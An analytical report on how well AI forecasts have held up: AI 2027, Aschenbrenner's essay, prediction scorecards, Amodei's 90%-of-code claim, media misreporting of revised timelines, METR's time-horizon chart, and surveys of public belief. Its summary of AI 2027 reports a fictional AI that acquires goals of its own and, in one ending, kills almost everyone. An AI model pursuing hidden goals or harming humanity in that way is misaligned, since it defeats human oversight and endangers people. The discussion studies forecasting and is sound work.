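FutureSearch's forecasters were the most cautious contributors to the original timelines for *AI 2027*. They expected AI to outperform the best programmers at leading companies by 2032. In April 2026 FutureSearch moved this to 2031, citing events that resembled the scenario. For example, Anthropic's Mythos had become a very capable hacker as a side effect of learning to code, much as a model does in the scenario. Other resemblances are looser. In the scenario, people who sympathize with AI safety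 lose their positions in 2027. The supposed match is the US government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which a judge then blocked. With enough events to choose from, people can find matches this loose for most stories, as Kurzweil did when he graded his own predictions "essentially correct".

The scenario used its authors' most likely dates, but their median dates were later. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore closer to what they expected than it sounds.

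### Technology, politics and deals

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a post he wrote during a weekend workshop in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the post claim by claim. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, and then agents built from those chatbots. He was also close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture. He expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and he has since said he was probably wrong about AI changing people's political views.

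Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and Chinese companies still compete with one another. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's largest numerical error was in its forecast of how much the public would worry about AI. The AI Digest forecasters made the same mistake.

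*Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, also has a mixed record. Spending on data centers has exceeded his projections, and AI's abilities have advanced roughly on his schedule. He expected freely downloadable models to fade as companies guarded their methods, but by mid-2026 the best Chinese ones were only months behind the leading American models. He also sketched a path on which one large company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026, a level that OpenAI and Anthropic reached only in combination. His most famous claim, that AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible, is still unresolved.

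The State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions each year for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That's 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Half credit makes a much bigger difference for the ten predictions made in 2025, which included two hits, five partial hits and three misses. It raises their score from 20% to 45%.

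The forecasters graded themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They did best on what companies would build and sell, scoring 75% with half credit for partial hits. They scored 38% on both investment and geopolitics, though each figure comes from only four predictions. On domestic policy they scored 67%, slightly better than on research. Their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, and this happened after the deadline.

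### Five loud predictions

AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11, and these five had verdicts.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | AI will outperform radiologists, so stop training them | 2021 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | AI will win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Hit |
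| Elon Musk, head of xAI | AI will be smarter than any human | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI agents will join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |

Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if these five were a random sample of loud predictions, one hit would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

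Some of the verdicts depend on how the graders read the prediction. Hinton said AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The Ledger tested this by counting radiologists, whose number in the United States rose 17% between 2014 and 2023. That's a fair test of his advice to stop training them, but it doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better. The verdict on Altman's agents is also debatable. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would behave "more like employees" in 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded that passage as fairly accurate.

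The only bold prediction on the Ledger that came true is the same Olympiad medal that superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely. The medal was also the tournament's clearest case of people underestimating AI progress.

Early deadlines also lower the result, as they did in Armstrong and Sotala's database of older AI predictions. Of the six open predictions, the Ledger lists three as on track and three as pending. One pending prediction, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is that human-level AI is about a decade away, so it can't fail until the 2030s.

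### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's forecast about code can count as a failure on one scorecard and nearly a success on another. In March 2025, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

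The first part has a number and a deadline, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everybody's, his number was far too high. Fortune (2026) reports that the share was much lower outside the leading AI companies, and gives Microsoft's figure for April 2025 as about 30%. The second part says only what "may" happen, so it would go ungraded under Luu's rules.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets Amodei's prediction charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. By October 2025, a month after the deadline, AI was writing perhaps half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged into its codebase, though a few teams were at 90%. Amodei nevertheless told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and then, when pressed, said that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists mostly repeated the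 first answer. The post treats this as more troubling than the missed prediction, and guesses that AI would reach 90% nine to 15 months after the original forecast.

That guess was probably a little early too. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged as of May 2026, 14 months after the forecast. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it needs to sell shares to the public. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Anthropic reported in the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code in September, but didn't define what counts as a contribution. So the forecast came true for Anthropic after about 18 months, which is three times Amodei's outer limit and just inside the range Todd would have allowed him.

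A version that anyone could have scored might read:

> There is a 65% chance that AI will write at least 90% of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's codebase in August 2025, according to a count that Anthropic publishes with its method.

Redwood Research estimated the 65% from Amodei's "three to six months," assuming his median was about four and a half months. Counting only merged code leaves out single-use scripts, and including them would raise AI's share. The forecast scores 0.42, worse than a coin toss, though one miss is little evidence about Amodei's calibration.

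Adding more deadlines makes the comparison fairer and shows how much the result depends on which deadlines are chosen. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic had both given probabilities for four dates. These numbers are invented, apart from the 65%, and are based on the assumption that Anthropic passed 90% between May and September 2026.

| Time after March 2025 | Had it happened? | Enthusiast says | Score | Sceptic says | Score |
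|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | No | 65% | 0.42 | 5% | 0.00 |
| 12 months | No | 85% | 0.72 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 18 months | Yes | 95% | 0.00 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 36 months | Yes | 99% | 0.00 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.29 | | 0.25 |

The enthusiast and the sceptic did about equally badly over all four deadlines. Checking only the first two will make the enthusiast look like a fool, while checking only the last two will do the same to the sceptic.

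### Why the scorecards differ

The Ledger scores forecasts by whether the event happened by the deadline, while Todd scores them by how close they were to the result. If something takes 18 months, forecasts of six weeks and six months are both misses on the Ledger. Todd's method rates the six-month forecast above one of ten years because it is closer.

The Ledger's method also can't identify forecasts that are too slow. Nearly all of its claims say that something will happen by a certain date, and such a claim can be wrong only by predicting too much. For example, the superforecasters predicted $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. Reworded as "at least $90 billion", that forecast came true in July and would count as a hit on the Ledger, but on Todd's scorecard it is an underestimate. A sceptic's forecast can fail on the Ledger only if someone writes it as a claim that AI will *not*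 do something by a given date, and such claims rarely become famous enough to list.

The results also depend on which predictions are graded. LEAP asks everyone the same questions, including people nobody has heard of, and many of its questions are about benchmarks and revenue, which have risen quickly. The Ledger selects famous predictions, and because a prediction has to be striking to be included, the list will contain more exaggeration than an ordinary sample of forecasts. Even if both sets of graders are scrupulous, the Ledger measures how reliable famous predictions are, while Todd measures what informed people expected.

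### Boldness, confidence and a single trend

Bold forecasts of AI's technical abilities and revenue were usually closer to the truth than cautious ones between early 2025 and late 2026. However, company leaders and *AI 2027* mostly overshot, and cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

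We can learn much less about confidence from this record, because most of these scorecards contain no probabilities. Where probabilities exist, people were too sure in both directions. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance, a confident forecast of little change that did worse than Amodei's implied 65%. Results fell inside Todd's stated ranges for three of his five formal forecasts and far above them for the other two. His ranges may have been too narrow, but five forecasts are too few to be sure.

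A forecast that Anthropic made in March 2025 will provide a better test. The company said it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research took this to mean a chance of about 50% and put its own estimate at 6%. It proposed to call the forecast false if, by the start of July 2027, AI plainly can't do AI research without human help. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Anthropic will score about 0.25 either way, while Redwood will score 0.004 if the forecast fails and 0.88 if it comes true.

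Redwood also worked out intermediate milestones, such as AI making research engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026. The evidence on that milestone is inconclusive. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median estimate in mid-2026 was that coding speed had doubled. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in an April survey, but Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate it.

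These results also share a cause, because FrontierMath scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue all rose when AI models improved faster than expected. If AI progress had slowed in 2025, the same superforecasters would now look accurate. By the formula that Grimmer and his co-authors used for elections, 20 forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones. The climate questions are among the few on these scorecards that track a different trend, and the bolder group did worse on them.

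## How the press and readers handled two AI forecasts

The scorecards grade forecasts as written, but most people learn about a famous forecast from a headline, a podcast or a friend. For one recent scenario, readers can check how much changed in the retelling by comparing newspaper reports with the dated record its authors published of their own estimates.

### A dated story with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the middle of 2025. Its AI systems learn to program well enough to speed up AI research. During 2027 they go from automating coding to superintelligence, far outperforming the best people at every mental task. China steals a copy, and OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own. A committee of officials and executives votes on how to respond. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going,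 and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

A panel of numerical forecasts runs beside the story, and separate research papers cover subjects such as computing power, the AI's likely goals and the expected dates. The team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that this rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

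Lifland gives several reasons for writing two endings, including a worry that a single ending would make the authors look more confident than they were. The two endings show that the authors were unsure how events would turn out. But both follow the same dates until the committee votes, so they don't show that the authors were also unsure when those events would happen.

The AI Futures Project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched one of the podcast interviews within a few weeks. Lifland had thought there was only about a 10% chance of so much attention. The audience figures are the project's own, and visitors to the long web page may not have finished it.

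### Why the story kept 2027

When the team began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, by which he meant AI that matches top human experts, was 2027. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The team kept the story's original timeline because moving it back by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting, and they all still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, or close to it.

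There is also a better reason for events in a story to happen earlier than its authors' median forecasts. The AI Futures Project explains that a stock market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest could each delay AI. If each has a 30% chance of happening, independently of the others, a story that includes only likely events will leave out all three, even though there is a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one happens.

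Lifland describes a similar problem with surprises in general. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any given month is that it won't happen, so a story made only of best guesses will contain too few surprises. He thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, though critics could have called each one implausible. The story already contained details the team thought unlikely, such as the AI's particular goals, which Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

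The authors say they stressed their uncertainty several times in the original text. On 22 November 2025, after the scenario had already been famous for more than seven months, they added a note to the introduction explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### A delay in the newspapers

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and in January newspapers reported that an expert, Kokotajlo, had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, begins by saying he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade press soon covered the story too. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced him as a "Leading AI Doomsayer", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival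 of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030.

The business magazine Inc distorted the forecast most. Its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and now expected superintelligence in 2034. In the scenario, humanity dies out in 2030, not 2027, and only in one of the endings. The article presented this possible future as a firm prediction.

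On 27 January, the AI Futures Project published a correction listing the mistakes it had found in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Most compared the authors' old modal year with a date from the new model, and the Washington Post also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median. Most also presented the date shown on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's settings.

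The table shows how much these choices matter for AGI. It treats a bare year as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year, old and new | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, old and new | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Old modal year with Kokotajlo's new median | 2027 | December 2030 | about 3.5 years |
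| Old modal year with Lifland's new median | 2027 | January 2035 | about 7.5 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but a careless comparison could make the change look three times as large as it was.

The forecasters accepted part of the blame, calling the comparison of modes with medians "tricky" because they hadn't shown their old medians or their new mode very prominently. A reporter in a hurry would have seen 2027 in the scenario's title and a later date on the new website, and naturally concluded that the forecast had moved from one to the other. The website did state, next to the graph, that the settings were Lifland's. Journalists attributed them to Kokotajlo anyway, probably because he was better known, and the project has since made his settings the default.

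The website's date was also weak because it came from a single run of the model with every input set to its median. The result of such a run can differ a good deal from the median of the full forecast. Lifland gives a related example. His median dates for automated coding and for AGI were about three years apart, 2032 and 2035, but his median for the gap between them was only about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails of late dates, so subtracting one median from the other doesn't give the median gap. Readers who do this will think Lifland expects a much slower transition than he does.

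Even a careful and friendly reader confused the modal year with the median. In his 2025 post *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. According to Kokotajlo's own record, he made that change in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out.

In experiments by Graeber and colleagues, people retelling forecasts left out most of what the speaker had said about their reliability, and much the same happened here. But the journalists also had to deal with a forecast that came with several different dates, a difficulty the experiments didn't include.

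### Earlier dates again

Three months after the stories about a delay, the authors moved their dates forward. Comparing their forecasts over time is hard because they changed the milestones as well as the dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
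| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that coding agents had improved faster than the project's forecasters expected. They now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had thought an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year after trying a new Anthropic model. The forecasters' medians for AGI also moved about a year and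 a half earlier, which reversed more than half of Kokotajlo's delay.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The paper defines this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

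The forecasters' main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which their scenario hadn't expected until five months later. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But if the estimate is about right, the model's range was probably too narrow.

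The full title of the November post ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. "Looks like" is a hedge, but the title omits both the condition that nobody slows down and the milestone the authors thought likely. The authors had objected in January when newspapers did much the same.

Nine days later, as other researchers were also announcing earlier dates, the military news site Defense One published Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". This is more careful than the January coverage because it keeps both "may" and "as soon as". As a summary of the AI Futures Project's forecast, though, it would name the wrong milestone, because an automated coder and superintelligence are different events.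 In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median gap between them was two years, with about a 20% chance of more than ten, though the November evidence pointed to a shorter gap.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than one possibility. He also separated six meanings of "timelines", including the dates when AI has some ability, when humans can no longer change course, and when everyone is dead. The Inc article had treated superintelligence and human extinction almost as one event.

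### A gripping story and its models

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the models behind the dates in *AI 2027*. titotal suspected that it had spread so widely because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. Casual readers would see the graphs and simulations and assume that solid analysis supported the story. The story also brought the models far more readers than a technical appendix usually gets.

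One of titotal's main targets was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete. In one version of the model, this length doubles again and again, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9*ⁿ*) / 0.1 months

However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 45 months, so the model predicts that AI will handle tasks of unlimited length in under four years. The initial task length hardly matters. AI that starts with 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of one working month (167 hours) after about 28 months, while AI that starts with tasks of 15 billionths of a second gets there after about 45 months, even without counting any speedup in research from AI.

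Peter Johnson, another critic, had already remarked that on this curve even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to AGI within a few years. The forecasters admitted that their implementation of the curve was quick and dirty, but they thought the objection unfair because they had never meant the curve to apply to such weak systems. They also argued that AI better than people at everything could complete tasks of any length, so if it ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. That argument seems sound, but it doesn't show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last, or that the acceleration has already begun.

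*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* conceded several errors and reported payments of $500 each to titotal and Johnson. With Lifland's settings, the corrections together moved one model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug titotal had found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median. The response also praised titotal's demonstration that six different curves fit the same data, with superhuman coding arriving anywhere from within a year to never.

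However, the date in the story didn't come from this model. Lifland told AXRP that the team finished the timeline forecasts fairly late and used them mainly to explain its reasoning. The model's errors therefore undermine the scenario less than they might seem to. But this also supports titotal's complaint, because readers who trusted the date based on the model were trusting a calculation that hadn't produced it.

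Kokotajlo and colleagues' best defence of their scenario is that it is concrete. They wrote that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. They compared the project to the war games that armed forces run about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. They also argued that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone.

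They have kept their side of this bargain by grading their own predictions in public and finding progress slower than the scenario. The books by Naisbitt and Toffler were too vague to grade. But grading helps only so much, because the first checkable predictions are about revenue and test scores, while the ones that frightened readers most, such as what a superintelligent AI would do to humanity, come last. Someone could test titotal's suspicion sooner by giving some people the story, some the models and some both, then asking them all how likely they think AGI is by 2027.

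### What the title gained and cost

Lifland thinks the name *AI 2027* was one reason so many people focused on the date more than the team had expected. He sees some good in this, because many readers came to accept that AGI might arrive soon, which was part of the message. But others fixed on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast. When the team invited bets, most of the offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Few people wrote the detailed alternative scenarios the team had hoped for.

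It is impossible to say how much of the audience the title attracted. Alexander's writing and the authors' reputations would have drawn readers under any name, and the team considered at least one title without a year, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. But a date is easier to remember and repeat, so the title probably helped. Its main drawback was that it gave journalists a deadline to report as "delayed", even though Kokotajlo's median had been later than 2027 from the first day. The authors could easily have avoided much of this by printing their medians under the title, which would have kept the memorable year but perhaps made the forecast less dramatic.

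If the main events of "AI 2027" do happen in 2027, its title will look very good, and people will remember that it named the year. Yet when it was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo gave it only about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of that year. They would deserve credit for taking an early date seriously, but not for having been sure of it.

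### METR's chart of task lengths

METR's chart of AI time horizons has no characters and no plot, but people have misread it too. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has paid people to do most of them against the clock. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵝ*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The chart plots these horizons against the systems' release dates, and over the long run they have doubled every six or seven months.

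A "time horizon of five hours" measures how hard a task is, though it sounds as if the AI can work alone for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the figure doesn't mean that AI can do half of any five-hour job. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

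People also read the chart too precisely. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026), by one of the original paper's main authors, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to nearly two years of progress at the long-run rate. The author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little point in caring whether a new model beat the previous best by 10% or 20%. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

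The 80% horizons that many forecasters use can also fall when an AI system improves. In the formula above, the 80% horizon equals *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), so it depends on the same two numbers as the 50% horizon. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a *β* of 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 1 hour. If a new version does better on long tasks and no worse on others, the fitted curve becomes flatter. With a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a *β* of 0.8, the 80% horizon falls to about 53 minutes.

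Another mistake is to apply the chart to work in general. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Its software tasks are also self-contained and have clear measures of success, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge that a new employee would lack. In *Where is my ten minute AGI*, Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails if AI can do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer is that horizons differ so much between kinds of work.

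Some critics think the chart deserves less influence even when people read it correctly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 scored between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, and the topics of those tasks were public. A company could raise its score by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of people, and argues that the chart spread because it gave "a sheen of rigor" to a story that many already believed. This argument resembles titotal's complaint about *AI 2027*.

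The criticism is stronger for single points on the chart than for the trend. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors of 25% or even 100% in some of those lengths barely affect the long-run doubling time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that other reasonable methods tend to lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% ones, but the results usually stay within the published ranges. The recent acceleration is less certain, because most of the longer tasks have estimated lengths rather than timings from real people, and a consistent error in those estimates could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

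That weakness also matters for *AI 2027*. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Its forecasting model also requires an assumption about how much each future doubling will speed up, and there is little data to base it on. According to METR, changing that assumption alone can move the model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

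## What the public and experts make of AI forecasts

The large audience for *AI 2027* doesn't show how many readers changed their minds. People can hear of a forecast without believing it, or believe it without acting on it, so few may end up acting. If 40% of the public hears a forecast, a fifth of those people come to believe it, and a tenth of the believers act on it, for example by retraining or signing a petition, then 0.8% of the public has acted.

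### What dates the public expects

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. They asked respondents whether AI would ever lead to various changes and, if they said yes, when they expected those changes.

| Expected change | Within 10 years | In 11 to 20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
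|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |

A headline could accurately report either of two findings about what Swedes expected. Most didn't expect machines ever to do all jobs as well as people, but among those who did, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, or roughly the late 2030s.

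The 72% who answered "never" may be less certain than they sound. The survey allowed only "will" or "will not", so someone who saw a 40% chance would probably have chosen "will not". Some respondents may not have had a settled view, since more expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job.

The survey had no question about which forecasts people had heard. Among people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence, those who rated their knowledge of AI more highly tended to give slightly later dates. This is weak evidence against the idea that people who follow AI closely simply adopt the earliest dates.

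### Reading a warning or a date

Experiments can show more directly whether a message changes beliefs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, depending on their group. A control group saw no headlines.

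The headlines about threats to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These shifts are small, about 6% or 7% of the scale's length. On a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run.

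Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from AI's present harms, and found no consistent sign that such warnings do. People rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophes no matter which headlines they had read.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in an AI forecast affects how people respond to it. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, with 2026, 2030 or 2060 as the date. The fourth read no date. According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, and they didn't increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation.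 Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but didn't change the policies people wanted.

Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a forecast of imminent disruption. If so, a bold date can make a forecast less persuasive. But a significant effect for 2060 and a non-significant one for 2026 don't show that the two dates had different effects. With about 610 people in each group, the experiment had only an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two dates, and it would have missed smaller differences more often.

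None of these experiments varied how certain the forecast sounded, which would most directly test whether confidence makes AI forecasts more persuasive. A study could tell some people that AI will replace most office workers by 2035, tell others that there is a 60% chance of this, and repeat both versions with a later date. It would need about 1,600 people per version to have the same four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions. A month later, the researchers could ask participants what they remembered and whether they had told anyone about the forecast, to see which version spread further.

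### An hour of argument

A longer, live argument may have more effect than a few headlines, at least on people new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The title is a very confident forecast, though it gives no date. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments, and the whole event lasted about an hour.

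*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times.

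Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They left more worried, though their views may have been the easiest to change back. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People answered the second survey straight after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. The study also can't show whether the speaker's certainty mattered, because nobody heard a more hedged version of the talk.

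### From belief to action

People can agree with a warning without acting on it. Before the Harvard talk, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Neither figure measures how many people had acted on that view.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about their knowledge of AI and automation, the economic effects they expected and the policies they wanted. They also recorded whether people signed petitions on Change.org, which brings the study closer to measuring action. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. Even so, AI had not become a strongly polarizing political issue in these countries.

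People may fully believe a forecast and still not act as expected. Someone who thinks AI will do every job by 2030 could decide that retraining is urgent or that it's pointless. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, these reactions could have cancelled out, leaving average support for retraining unchanged. Unchanged support for a policy therefore doesn't prove that people ignored the forecast.

### Experts who already have a view

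Experts seem harder to persuade than newcomers, though the evidence from short readings is weak. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI expertise, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090. They rated nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", before and after reading a short text. The text was either an excerpt from Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* or, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI.

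Participants generally reacted favorably to the readings, and their answers afterwards moved slightly toward greater concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a comparison between two texts would reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than 0.8 standard deviations. The result therefore doesn't show that the readings had no effect.

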